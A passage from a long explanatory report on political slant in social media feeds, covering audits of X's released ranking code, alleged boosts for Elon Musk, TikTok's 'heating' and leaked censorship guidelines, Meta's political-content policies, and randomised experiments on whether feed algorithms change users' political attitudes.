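A feed can also treat groups differently without favouring a party. In *Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 80 YouTube accounts on cars, sport and gaming, which have mostly male audiences, and 80 on style, how-to videos and personal vlogs, which have more female ones. A fifth of every account's viewing was news and politics. Over the last 50 of 150 rounds, political videos made up 17.2% of recommendations to the style, how-to and vlog accounts and 13.4% of those to the car, sport and gaming accounts.

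The topics differed as well. Male-coded accounts got more on crime and defence, while female-coded accounts got more on international affairs and culture. The accounts differed only in viewing habits, so YouTube was responding to those, and a woman who watches gaming videos would presumably get the "male" mix. The gap is modest, but it means that someone's hobbies can affect which topics they see in political news.

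### Users, popularity or the operator

A political slant in a feed has three main explanations. Each user's own reactions may steer their feed. Some content may also be more plentiful or more popular across the platform, so that everyone gets more of it. Both of these would be learned slants. The third explanation is operator selection, in which the operator has chosen to promote the content.

The possible explanations for a feed's slant make different predictions. If the slant comes from personal reactions, feeds should diverge according to what each user does. If it comes from a platform-wide popularity effect, everyone's feed should shift in the same direction, and the shift should vanish once researchers account for popularity. The operator's influence is the hardest explanation to rule out because an operator could produce almost any pattern.

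People's reactions to posts are a good explanation for why feeds amplify hostility. Researchers at Northwestern University's Kellogg School built their own engagement-based ranking for the social network Bluesky and tested it around the 2024 election. It amplified moral, emotional and toxic posts, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling*. A ranking that follows what people react to can produce this result without anyone at a platform wanting it.

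Hostility might also account for part of the partisan tilt. In the 2023 Twitter data, right-leaning accounts stirred up conflict in an average of 30% of their posts, against 22% for left-leaning accounts and 12% for neutral ones. Once Efstratiou and colleagues adjusted for this, verification status, whether Musk had replied to or reposted the account, and some other features, right-leaning accounts no longer gained more exposure than neutral ones. Left-leaning accounts still lost exposure, so account behavior does not explain the whole gap between left and right.

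Personal reactions explain less of why people see more of the side they oppose. On X, Democrats and Republicans got nearly equal additions of right-leaning accounts, although they presumably react to those accounts very differently. The AI agents could not reply to posts, so the loop that Epstein and colleagues describe cannot be why left-leaning agents got more right-leaning posts. But the agents could open the replies under a post, and X may have counted that as a sign of interest.

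Users' own choices strongly affect how partisan their media diet is, especially on YouTube. Milli and colleagues review studies that found people often reach extreme channels through their own subscriptions and links on other sites, although critics had long suspected YouTube's recommendations of leading people down "rabbit holes" to extreme videos. The experiment with YouTube bots described earlier also suggests that users' choices matter, since following the recommendations led to less partisan viewing.

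Twitter's algorithm showed supporters of the two parties more of the same accounts than the chronological feed did. On a scale where 0 means people see the same accounts regardless of party and 1 means complete separation, the chronological feeds in the 2023 data scored 0.15 and the algorithmic feeds 0.06. Users' choices of whom to follow had sorted them by party, and the algorithm partly undid this, mostly by showing everyone more right-leaning accounts.

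A platform-wide effect best fits these equal additions, and nothing clearly contradicts it on X. Ibrahim and colleagues tested it directly on TikTok by simulating recommendations that followed likes, views, shares, comments or follower counts. None of the simulations reproduced the tilt they had observed. They also calculated that a hidden measure of popularity could explain the tilt only if the parties' videos differed on that measure 98 times as much as they differed in likes. But if the two parties' videos get almost the same number of likes, 98 times the difference may still be small. TikTok also predicts how long people will watch. Outsiders cannot see those predictions, and attack videos may hold attention longer.

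A simulation by Tan and colleagues illustrates how a slant of this kind could grow without anyone intending it. They gave simulated users random interests in 21 political issues and had the software recommend content from similar users, with a small bonus for users who shared a gender label. The two groups drifted towards different issues, although nothing linked either gender to any issue at the start. But the researchers added the bonus themselves, and it is unknown whether YouTube's software learns anything equivalent.

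The rightward tilt on Twitter cannot have begun with Musk, because Huszár and colleagues measured it before he bought the company. Twitter staff took part in that study, which makes a secret political instruction at the time unlikely. Musk could still have added to the tilt later. The contrast between TikTok and YouTube doesn't show whether operators cause the slant, because the two have different owners and different audiences, and either difference could explain opposite slants.

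Operators can also slant a feed politically while pursuing another goal. In the 2023 data, accounts that often linked to other websites lost reach, and the biggest losers included the Associated Press, the *New York Times* and the BBC. Efstratiou and colleagues suggest that the algorithm may have been optimizing to keep people on Twitter. If staff set that goal, they made a commercial choice that also affected which news people saw.

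The most suspicious pattern in the feed data involves Musk's account. Among 376 participants, balanced between left and right, it appeared in 94 chronological feeds and 179 algorithmic ones. The US president's account, which ranked second in both, appeared in 74 chronological feeds and 68 algorithmic ones. An interaction with Musk was also the strongest predictor of whether another account gained exposure, and he had interacted with about twice as many right-leaning accounts as chance would predict. Popularity could explain all of this, since more participants followed Musk than any other account and a reply from him exposes any account to a huge audience. A setting that favoured the owner would produce the same pattern. The code that Twitter released a month later contained a label for posts written by Musk, although the company probably used it only for testing and monitoring.

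## How operators choose what gets through

Feed data alone cannot distinguish the effect of Elon Musk's popularity from that of a setting in his favour, so it helps to examine the settings. Operators have five main kinds of setting, and users can see very little of most of them.

### The operator's means

An operator's most far-reaching choice is the ranking model's goal, meaning which reactions it predicts and how much each adds to a post's score. PPC Land's *How X's algorithm silently kills your links without explicitly penalizing them* points out that the code X released in January 2026 predicts many kinds of click, but not clicks on links to other websites. Opening a linked article therefore adds nothing to the post's score, even when the article is why people value the post. PPC Land calls this indirect censorship with plausible deniability. The code establishes only that the prediction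 is missing, but X's engineers had evidently thought about links, because Bekavac and Mayer found a prediction for opening them in an experimental model from the year before. Users can't see these choices, so they don't notice that newspaper reports turn up a little less often than they would under another formula.

An eligibility rule determines whether a post is considered for a feed at all. Brazil's 2026 election produced an unusually public example. The country's electoral court bars platforms from showing a candidate's posts to anyone who doesn't follow that candidate, according to Jornal de Brasília's *X aponta lacunas em regra do TSE sobre exclusão de candidatos* (2026). X changed its Brazilian feed in August to comply, and a US State Department official called the change censorship (Morales, *X Changes Brazil Election Algorithm, and the US Calls It Censorship*, 2026). X then broke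 the rule, updated its software again and, by the end of the month, was asking for the rule to be suspended.

The court wanted to stop companies' algorithms from treating candidates unequally, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Após descumprir regra, X atualiza algoritmo para impedir que perfil de candidato* (2026). But the rule itself favors famous incumbents, who keep their millions of followers, over unknown challengers, who lose the easiest way to find any. Brazilians who missed the news would see fewer candidates without knowing why.

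Boosts and penalties change the score of a post that is already being considered. In X's August 2026 code, one program looks for coordinated spam in replies and sets the score of any reply it catches to zero. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability*, a blogger's reading of that code, found that the program ignores threads started by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers and exempts replies from accounts with a high internal reputation score or the grey badge that X gives to governments and officials.

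Such exemptions have decent reasons behind them. Spam under a tiny account reaches few people, and wrongly silencing a health ministry during an epidemic could do real harm. But the exemptions still determine who gets less scrutiny, and X did not mention them when it announced the release.

Staff can also place particular items by hand. A hand-placed video looks like any other recommendation unless the operator labels it, so viewers assume that the algorithm picked it or that it was popular.

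Default settings are the easiest operator choices to see, since they usually appear in a menu. X opens on For You, and a user who prefers the chronological feed has to switch. A default has a large effect when people don't know they can change it.

### What auditors found in X's code

Bekavac and Mayer's November 2026 audit of X searched systematically for such settings. Researchers rarely get to do this. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 algorithm audits that found only one that had inspected source code, and it concerned news apps.

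The version they read dates from September 2025 and runs to about 615,000 lines, too many to read from start to finish. So they began with the finished For You feed and worked backwards, following each decision to the code and data behind it. They recorded 13 dead ends, where a decision depended on something X had not released.

They also checked that the feed still used each piece of code before drawing conclusions from it. X had left parts of its 2023 system in the files, including filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and web addresses. Nothing in the 2025 feed uses those filters, so their presence in the files doesn't show that X was suppressing its competitors.

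Bekavac and Mayer found several kinds of special treatment:

| Who or what | What the September 2025 code does | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Authors who pay for the blue badge | Gives the badge to the ranking model as an input; puts badge holders first in a service used for push notifications | Whether the badge raises or lowers a post's score in the feed |
| Viewers who pay for Premium | Passes their status to the system that sets ranking parameters | Which parameters differ for them |
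| "Evergreen" posts and videos | Gives them extra ways to become candidates (off by default) | Who or what selects them |
| Posts that X's language model Grok labels as gore, adult, spam or violent | Removes them (off by default) | How Grok decides |
| Posts that Grok labels as left, right or neutral | Counts how many each viewer gets (logging off by default) | Whether other systems at X use the counts |

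These are off by default in the published files, but X can switch any of them on while the system is running, including for only some users.

The paid badge has the clearest history. In the first 2023 release, the software multiplied the scores of a badge holder's posts by 4 for followers and by 2 for everyone else. The Knight First Amendment Institute explained that the audience does not grow by the same factor as the score. Quadrupling a score might lift a post from 200th place to first for one viewer but make no difference to another who would have seen it at the top anyway. By 2025 the multipliers were gone, and the badge was one of many inputs to the ranking model.

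That change makes it harder to say who is responsible. The model may learn to favour badge holders if they tend to get more replies, or to rank them lower if people tend to block them. X chose to give the model data on who pays, but whether paying helps or hurts an account, and by how much, would depend on what the model learns from users' behaviour.

The political labels appear to be only for tracking and not to affect recommendations. A comment in the code describes them this way, and Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, score or model input in the release that uses them. X can still count how much left-wing and right-wing material each user sees, and it does not tell users about this.

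Grok also rates posts as "low quality" or "slop", but the release doesn't define either term. A label's name is weak evidence of what it covers. Bekavac and Mayer give the example of Muse, Meta's AI agent, which reports that certain blocked websites are on a "safety blocklist". The list includes the *New York Times*, the BBC and the Associated Press.

The audit covers a system that X has since rewritten. X published a separate repository in January 2026, after Bekavac and Mayer had begun, and they did not analyse it.

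### Why published code is not proof

X has released more of its algorithm over time. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, noted that the 2023 release lacked key parameters, the trained model and the data. X left the weights out of the January 2026 release, citing "security reasons", and disclosed nothing about its training data, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*. The August release included the weights and made the published code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report carried in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

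Two important parts are still missing. One is the trained model that X uses. Outsiders can run a small demonstration version, but X states in its documentation that the production model is larger, without giving its size. The model produces every probability in the formula, so outsiders can't reproduce X's results from the formula alone.

The other missing part is the set of instructions for X's content classifiers, the language models that check whether a post is spam or breaks a rule. According to a note in the code, X left them out to make the system harder to game. *What's missing*, an unsigned guide to the release, reports that X also replaced several severity thresholds with a dummy value of 9.99.

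X has a serious reason to keep the instructions secret, since a spammer who had them could rewrite a message until it got through. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether a classifier is harsher on some opinions than on others. X has at least limited what the spam classifier can do alone. Onyx Digital Intelligence found that ordinary code discards the language model's verdict in several situations, for example if the person who started the thread has already replied to the suspected spammer.

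Even a complete release would not prove what X runs. A company can publish one program and run another, or change a setting an hour after publishing the right one. An outsider could run the public code and compare the result with a real feed, but a mismatch might only mean that the demonstration model is weaker than the real one. Grok's labels make the comparison harder, because a language model can label the same post differently the second time.

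Public code also goes out of date. Musk said in March 2023 that X would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but the repository Bekavac and Mayer audited received only two substantive updates after its first release.

In July 2026 Musk promised to publish all of X's code and let third parties check that it matches what runs on the company's servers, as reported in The News International's *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'* (2026). Such a check would answer the main objection, provided the reviewers could choose when to look and see the live settings as well as the code.

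X also lets users see part of how it treats them. According to *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026), the company said it wanted people to be able to find out "whether a platform is limiting their reach". Anyone who has posted at least ten times in the past month can download a file listing the labels that X put on their account or posts. But a user with no labels may still be at a disadvantage, because when X boosts someone else's posts, the posts they overtake move down without getting a label.

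Published code is most useful for working out what to ask. A regulator could demand the scores X gives matched posts with the badge input switched on and off, rather than ask whether it favours paying customers. For most other platforms, outsiders have no code and must rely on announcements, leaks and statistics.

### Admitted by the company

Meta has openly reduced how much political content it shows people and later increased it again. It made temporary changes to its ranking around the 2020 US election. From 2021 it reduced "civic content", which covers elections, politics and social issues, in Facebook's feed. In February 2024 it announced that Instagram and Threads would stop recommending political posts from accounts a user did not follow. The limit applied by default, though users could turn the recommendations back on. Many people learned of it only the following month, when posts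 explaining how to change the setting spread.

Meta said its users had asked for less politics. This is plausible, given how Twitter users rated the political tweets the algorithm selected in the study by Milli and colleagues. But "social issues" is a broad category, so someone who posts about abortion, policing or climate change could lose reach without mentioning a party.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in January 2023 that politics had fallen from about 6% of what people viewed in Facebook's feed to under 3%. Facebook's setting was neutral between parties, but the *Journal* reported that views of the news publishers Facebook rated as high quality fell more than views of less trusted ones, and that complaints about misinformation rose.

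In January 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's global affairs chief, called the company's policy of showing less political content "pretty blunt" in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* and announced its reversal. Meta would again treat political posts from followed accounts much like other posts, and would recommend more politics to people whose behaviour suggested they wanted it. The announcement came two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, and critics saw it as an attempt to please him. The timing fits that reading but doesn't establish a motive.

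### Shown in documents or by insiders

TikTok staff can push a chosen video into people's feeds until it reaches a set number of views, a practice the company calls heating. Emily Baker-White revealed this in her January 2023 Forbes article, *TikTok's Secret "Heating" Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral*, using internal documents and interviews with current and former employees. According to one document, heated videos accounted for 1% to 2% of all daily views. TikTok did not deny the practice but said that promoted content made up about 0.002% of videos in For You feeds.

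The two figures may both be right, because one counts views and the other seems to count videos. If two videos in every 100,000 (0.002%) were heated and together drew 1% to 2% of all views, each had about 500 to 1,000 times the average audience. The company's figure also covered only the US, while the document may have covered a wider area. The share of views matters more for a viewer. Someone who watches 200 videos a day would see two to four heated ones on average, with nothing to identify them as heated.

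TikTok said it promotes videos to add variety and introduce celebrities and new creators. Every platform needs some exploration of this kind. But according to Forbes, TikTok also used heating to court influencers and brands for business partnerships, and some employees heated their own accounts or those of people close to them. The documents show that TikTok could promote a political message by hand, but they contain no evidence that it did so in the US.

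The best evidence of a boost for Musk also comes from insiders. During the Super Bowl on 12 February 2023, a post by President Biden got about 29 million views and a similar one by Musk got about 9 million. Two days later, Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in the newsletter Platformer (*Yes, Elon Musk created a special system for showing you all his tweets first*) that around 80 engineers had then worked through the night, and that they had exempted Musk's posts from Twitter's filters and multiplied the posts' scores by 1,000.

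A factor that large outweighs everything else in the scoring formula. It would raise a post's score from 0.0001, normally too low to be shown, to 0.1, higher than both posts in the earlier example of Ben's feed. Many users complained that week that their feeds were full of Musk's posts.

Musk at first joked about the complaints and promised to adjust the algorithm. He later denied that Twitter had boosted his posts above normal levels, and blamed a bug that had made replies too prominent. The bug might explain some of the flood, but not the multiplier that Platformer's sources described. No outsider has seen the code, so the only evidence is those sources' accounts and what users saw that week, but it is still stronger than the label for Musk's posts in the 2023 code.

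Leaked documents also show that TikTok once restricted topics sensitive to China. In September 2019 Alex Hern published parts of its moderation guidelines in the *Guardian* article *Revealed: how TikTok censors videos that do not please Beijing*. The guidelines covered Tiananmen Square, Tibetan independence and the banned religious group Falun Gong. Moderators were to remove some videos on these topics and hide others from everyone except the person who had posted them, who would see no sign of the restriction. TikTok replied that it had retired those guidelines in May 2019.

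### Inferred from statistics

It is harder to establish whether TikTok still holds such topics back. In *Information manipulation on TikTok and its relation to American users' beliefs about China* (2025), Finkelstein and colleagues used new accounts to search TikTok, Instagram and YouTube for terms such as "Tiananmen" and "Uyghur". TikTok returned less material critical of China's government than the other two. Popularity did not seem to explain this, because TikTok's users liked and commented on critical videos nearly four times as much as favourable ones, yet its search returned nearly three times as many favourable videos as critical ones.

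The comparison accounts for popularity but not for how many videos of each kind are uploaded. Chinese state media and travel vloggers may upload more cheerful videos about Xinjiang to TikTok than to Instagram, and a search engine that matched words impartially would then return more of them on TikTok. TikTok called an earlier version of the research flawed and said accounts following a script do not reflect what real users experience.

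In December 2024 a US federal appeals court with access to government evidence upheld the law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or see it banned. The court noted that the government had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the US. But the government did say that ByteDance had censored content in other countries in response to Chinese demands, and the judges remarked that TikTok had never directly denied manipulating content at China's direction. So although past restriction is well documented, continuing restriction in the US is still inferred from search results.

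Statistical evidence suggests that Musk's posts received a second boost. In *A computational analysis of potential algorithmic bias on platform X* (2024), Graham and Andrejevic looked for a sudden change in views, reposts and likes for prominent accounts, and found one around 13 July 2024, the day Musk endorsed Trump. Afterwards, views of Musk's posts rose by 138% and reposts by 238%, much more than for the other accounts they examined.

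A gunman tried to kill Trump the same day, which would have increased interest in political posts on any platform, especially those by Musk, who had just endorsed Trump. Musk's views, reposts and likes all rose, as they would with a surge of real interest, but a boost from X would probably raise all three as well.

The comparison of other accounts by party is more suggestive. Republican-leaning accounts gained views relative to Democratic-leaning ones, but did not gain reposts or likes. A change in the algorithm could explain this, but so could curious visitors who read posts without reacting. The number of accounts was small, and X had closed the free data access that a larger study would need. Without records from inside X, the 2024 case is much weaker than the one from 2023.

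### Alleged

On 22 January 2026 a new joint venture took over TikTok's US business. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each hold 15%, and ByteDance keeps just under 20%. The venture took over decisions about what Americans may post and said it would retrain the recommendation algorithm on data from US users. Because Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison is an ally of Trump, many users expected the platform to favour the administration.

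Within days, users complained that they could not upload videos about federal immigration agents, who had just shot a man dead in Minneapolis, or that such videos got no views. Others could not send the word "Epstein" in private messages. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced a review of whether TikTok was censoring content critical of Trump. TikTok said that a power cut at a data centre had caused a chain of failures, and that it had no rule against the name.

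A power cut should affect cooking videos as much as political ones, and its effects should end once engineers have repaired the system, whereas suppression should target certain topics and continue after the repair. Individual complaints can't show which one happened, because people have reason to suspect censorship when a protest video fails to upload but just try again when a cooking video does. A useful test would compare many matched uploads on different subjects, both during the failure and after it.

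The retraining could affect the feed more than anything users complained about that week. A model trained only on Americans' behaviour may rank political content differently from one trained on a wider population, even if none of the new owners asks for it. An outsider who measured a shift in the feed would have to work out whether the new data or the new management caused it.

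## Whether changing a feed changes opinions

Randomised experiments can test whether a slanted feed changes people's minds, but their results look contradictory. Removing the algorithm from Facebook and Instagram feeds for three months made no measurable difference to users' political attitudes. On X, using the algorithm for seven weeks moved some people to the right, and seeing fewer hostile posts for a week made people feel warmer towards the other party.

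### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment in the summer of 2023 without X's involvement. The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. At the start, 76% used the algorithmic feed, X's default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them $2.50 to stay on it until a second survey about seven weeks later. 4,965 people completed that survey.

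Because participants started on different feeds, the study amounts to two experiments. One tests the effect of turning the algorithm on for people who began on the chronological feed, and the other tests the effect of turning it off for people who began on the algorithmic feed.

Turning it on had an effect. The researchers combined all their questions about policy and current political news into one index. On that index, people who switched to the algorithmic feed ended up 0.12 s.d. more conservative than people who stayed on the chronological one, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. The raw answers make the shift easier to picture:

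| | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to algorithmic feed | Already on algorithmic feed, whatever their assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of policy priorities that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43–44% |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 22–23% |
| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 40–41% |

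Turning the algorithm off had no measurable effect. The index moved 0.017 s.d. in a conservative direction, with a margin of error of roughly 0.045 s.d. either way. Because 3,759 people took part in this half of the experiment, the estimate is precise enough to rule out a return to the left as large as the shift to the right.

The last column of the table fits the idea that the algorithm changes people's opinions once and that the change lasts. After seven weeks, people who had turned the algorithm on gave much the same answers as people who had used it all along. But the long-standing users were younger and less likely to have a degree, so part of the resemblance may be a coincidence.

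Participants' views on Ukraine and Trump's legal troubles changed somewhat, but neither switch affected which party they identified with. Neither affected their affective polarization either, which is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own side and towards the other.

### How large 0.12 s.d. is

If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.12 s.d. would move someone from the middle of the group to a position more conservative than about 55% of it. If one person were picked at random from those who turned the algorithm on and one from those who didn't, the first would be more conservative about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if the algorithm had no effect. In the raw answers, the algorithm led about one person in 18 to call the Trump investigations unacceptable who would not otherwise have done so, and kept about one in 14 from having a good opinion of Zelensky.

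The direct effect on the country as a whole would be much smaller. About 10% of US adults regularly get news on X. If all of their opinions shifted by 0.12 standard deviations and nobody else's did, the average American's would shift by 0.012 standard deviations, which no opinion poll could detect.

The effect also seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents. Democrats' opinions hardly changed, although the sample was too small to test this difference reliably. This was even though the algorithm changed Democrats' feeds more. It raised the share of conservative posts from 5.4% to 9.3% of the political posts shown to Democrats, and from 52.4% to 54.2% of those shown to everyone else. A few extra conservative posts may persuade people who are already half inclined to agree but irritate people who aren't.

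### Why turning the algorithm off might change nothing

Gauthier and colleagues looked for an explanation in what people saw and whom they followed. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in each feed for several hundred participants. Posts from news outlets made up 26.7% of the chronological feed but 11.3% of the algorithmic one, a 58% drop. The share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%, and the share of entertainment posts also rose.

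People who turned the algorithm on began following some of the accounts it showed them. By the end, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The new follows also changed their chronological feeds, which contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched.

This could explain why the two halves of the experiment differ. Someone who has used the algorithmic feed for years has probably already followed the accounts it recommended, so they would still see posts from those accounts after turning the algorithm off. The recorded feeds support this, since conservative content rose clearly when people turned the algorithm on but did not change significantly when they turned it off.

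The last step, from follows to opinions, is the weak point. The researchers randomised the feed but not the follows, so they could show that the algorithm changed both follows and opinions, but not that the follows kept the opinions in place. People may hold on to a view once they have formed it, even if nothing in their feed reminds them of it. The 60% figure is also imprecise because few people ran the extension. It corresponds to 9 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 2.6 to 15.5.

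The experiment has other limits. The half that showed an effect included 1,206 people, 580 of whom turned the algorithm on. For most participants, the researchers had only self-reports of whether they stayed on the assigned feed, and 85% said they did so always or most of the time. Among those with the extension, 89% were on the right feed when it checked. When people ignore their assignment, the effect usually looks smaller than it is, so noncompliance is unlikely to have produced the result.

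A harder problem is that the people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it. They were older and better educated than the others and used X more for hard news. Reweighting the two groups to match on such traits made little difference, but the researchers acknowledge that no survey captures everything. Someone who has switched off an algorithm may want more control than other users, and may react differently when the algorithm comes back. Most of these users had presumably seen the algorithmic feed before, since it is the default, so the experiment measures the effect of returning to it rather than seeing it for the first time. One of the outside experts consulted for Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) pointed out that the experiment can't be used to draw conclusions about people who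 are new to X.

Another of those experts, the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, thinks the rightward direction may be specific to the setting. He thinks the algorithm promoted whatever drew the most engagement, which in the US in 2023 happened to be conservative content. The same ranking might push people to the left in another country.

### The null result on Facebook and Instagram

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), the best-known experiment on feeds, came out three years before the one on X and found no political effect. The researchers worked with Meta during the 2020 US election and recruited adult users in August through invitations at the top of their Facebook and Instagram feeds. They randomly assigned some participants to a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December, while the rest kept the algorithmic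 one.

*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that people given a chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, liked and commented less, and turned to TikTok and YouTube instead. On Facebook, the share of content from sources on the user's own political side fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from the opposing side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. Uncivil content dropped by almost half, but content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds.

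Yet the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups in affective polarization, how far apart the two sides were on the issues, knowledge of the election or the news, or whether people said they had voted.

Three other experiments from the same collaboration made different changes to feeds and also found no effect on opinions. One removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds, which cut the share of untrustworthy news sources from 6.2% to 2.5%. Another reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third and found no effect on any of eight measures of attitudes. The third, described in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, removed political ads for six weeks from the feeds of randomly chosen users in a sample of more than 60,000 people across the two platforms. Knowledge, polarization, turnout and opinions of the candidates did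 not detectably change.

Guess and colleagues suggested several reasons for their null result, including that three months might be too short and that the participants' friends still had algorithmic feeds, which influenced what those friends saw and passed on. Stars and Stripes (2023) reported a different objection from Frances Haugen, the former Facebook product manager who leaked thousands of the company's documents in 2021. She said that by the autumn of 2020, thousands of users had already joined huge groups whose posts would flood a chronological feed as well. She anticipated the finding about follows on X, since Facebook groups, like the conservative accounts there, would carry the algorithm's earlier influence into a feed that no longer uses it.

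### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

During the experiment, Meta was also changing the algorithm that served as the comparison. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that the company had introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures around the election, many of them to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud, and that Guess and colleagues had not reported them. Using a separate set of Meta's data, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of Facebook news views that went to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment.

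Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, so if the chronological feed's level of untrustworthy content is set at 100, the algorithmic feed's level is about 59. If the emergency measures caused the whole 24% fall and affected only the algorithmic feed, the level under the usual algorithm would have been 59 ÷ 0.76, or about 78. By this rough calculation, the usual algorithm would still have shown people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, but the difference would have been about half as large.

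The true correction could be smaller or larger, because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and their periods don't match exactly. Little is also known about when each measure applied. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, reviewed a leaked congressional memo that he had helped to write, which describes 12 of the 63 measures. For instance, Meta demoted posts containing phrases about voter fraud until 30 November, and withdrew some of its limits on probable hate speech in early December. Both changes came before the experiment ended, so participants who kept the algorithmic feed did not have the same algorithm throughout.

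Jackson reports that the researchers stood by their methods and results, and noted that they had warned against the simpler conclusions Meta drew. Their paper does say that a different ranking system might have given different results.

The objection mostly concerns what people saw. It weakens the claim that Facebook's usual algorithm protects people from misinformation, but it doesn't show that the feed changed attitudes. It does narrow the null result on attitudes, because the experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of the algorithm. A comparison with the everyday version might have found a larger effect, but outsiders can't run it. Bagchi and colleagues also worry that in any study of this kind, a company that knows it is being studied could improve its algorithm until the study ends.

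### Moving hostile posts up or down

A chronological feed changes many things at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) showed people more or less political hostility but otherwise left the feed as X arranged it.

In the summer of 2024, the researchers recruited Democrats and Republicans and kept those whose For You feeds contained at least 5% political posts. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model before displaying it. The model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hatred of the other party, support for violence and opposition to any cooperation between the parties. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile. Hostile posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

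The study lasted ten days, with the feeds unchanged for the first three. For the next seven, one group of participants had hostile posts moved far down their feeds, so that they saw 91% fewer than a control group. In a parallel experiment, participants saw 23% more hostile posts. The added posts came from other participants' feeds and were chosen to match the viewer's politics. 1,256 people completed one experiment or the other.

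Afterwards, participants rated the opposing party's supporters on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who had seen fewer hostile posts rated them 2.1 points warmer than their control group did, and people who had seen more rated them 2.5 points colder. The effects did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. Anger and sadness also changed by 4 to 5 points out of 100 in surveys inside the feed, but these changes did not appear in the survey after the experiment.

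The effects are small and imprecise. The confidence interval for the warmer group runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero. The result is more convincing because the two experiments had opposite effects, as they should if hostile posts make people more hostile. Piccardi and colleagues compare the change to about three years of rising polarization in the US, which makes it sound large because the yearly rise is small.

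Nobody checked whether the effect lasted. The closest thing to a test is *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which used the same technique for six months around the 2024 election. It tested five new rankings on 9,386 people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer. Some moved up posts with qualities such as compassion or careful reasoning, and one of those also moved down insults and outrage. Others replaced political posts with ones that should appeal to both parties or that broke political stereotypes, and the last added news from reliable outlets.

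Taken together, the five new rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 s.d. The gap between how people rated the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees out of 100, partly because people rated their own party less warmly. All five rankings had estimated effects in the same direction, but only the one that also demoted outrage (0.042 s.d.) and the one that added news (0.044 s.d.) had a clear effect individually. Support for political violence, empathy with the other side and knowledge of the news did not change.

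An effect this size should be treated with caution, especially because it was one of ten outcomes the researchers tested. If nothing had changed, ten independent tests would still produce at least one "significant" result about 40% of the time. The result for added news is also hard to reconcile with Gauthier and colleagues' experiment. If extra news makes people less polarized, X's ordinary algorithm, which removes more than half of the news outlets' posts, should have made them more polarized, and it didn't. On the other hand, the extension worked only on computers, while most people scroll on their phones, so it re-ranked only part of what participants saw.

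Feeds can also affect what people believe about one another, even when their own political opinions don't change. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes an eight-week Kellogg School experiment on Bluesky that gave participants an engagement-based feed, a chronological one or one that reduced the influence of the most extreme users. According to Kellogg Insight, people with the engagement-based feed overestimated how much the two parties disliked each other and were worse at judging what most users considered normal.

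### Tests on artificial platforms

Researchers who build their own platform control everything people see on it and don't need anyone's permission. Liu and colleagues (2025) used this approach to test the "filter bubble" theory, which holds that recommendations that suit a person's views gradually make those views more extreme. In experiments with YouTube recommendations, they found that short-term exposure had limited effects on polarization, but the theory is about months or years of watching. Stray and colleagues also caution that results from simulated platforms may not carry over to real ones.

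A Danish and German team got a clearer effect with a much simpler set-up, which the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* beliefs describes. First, 500 Americans, half of them liberal and half conservative, voted 72 short posts up or down. The posts argued about six topics, such as social media regulation and religion, and some concerned forecasts that could turn out right or wrong. Then 1,000 other people stated their beliefs on the same topics, read a feed of three posts on each and stated their beliefs again. Only the method of choosing the posts differed:

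- at random
- by total engagement, whether approving or not
- by approval from the reader's own political side
- by approval from both sides, known as bridging
- by how much the post was likely to improve the group's accuracy, which the researchers call intelligence-based ranking

Choosing posts that the reader's own side approved of left people with the most polarized and least accurate beliefs of the five methods, but readers found these posts more insightful. Bridging brought liberals and conservatives closer together on some topics, and intelligence-based ranking made factual judgements more accurate than random or engagement-based choice did.

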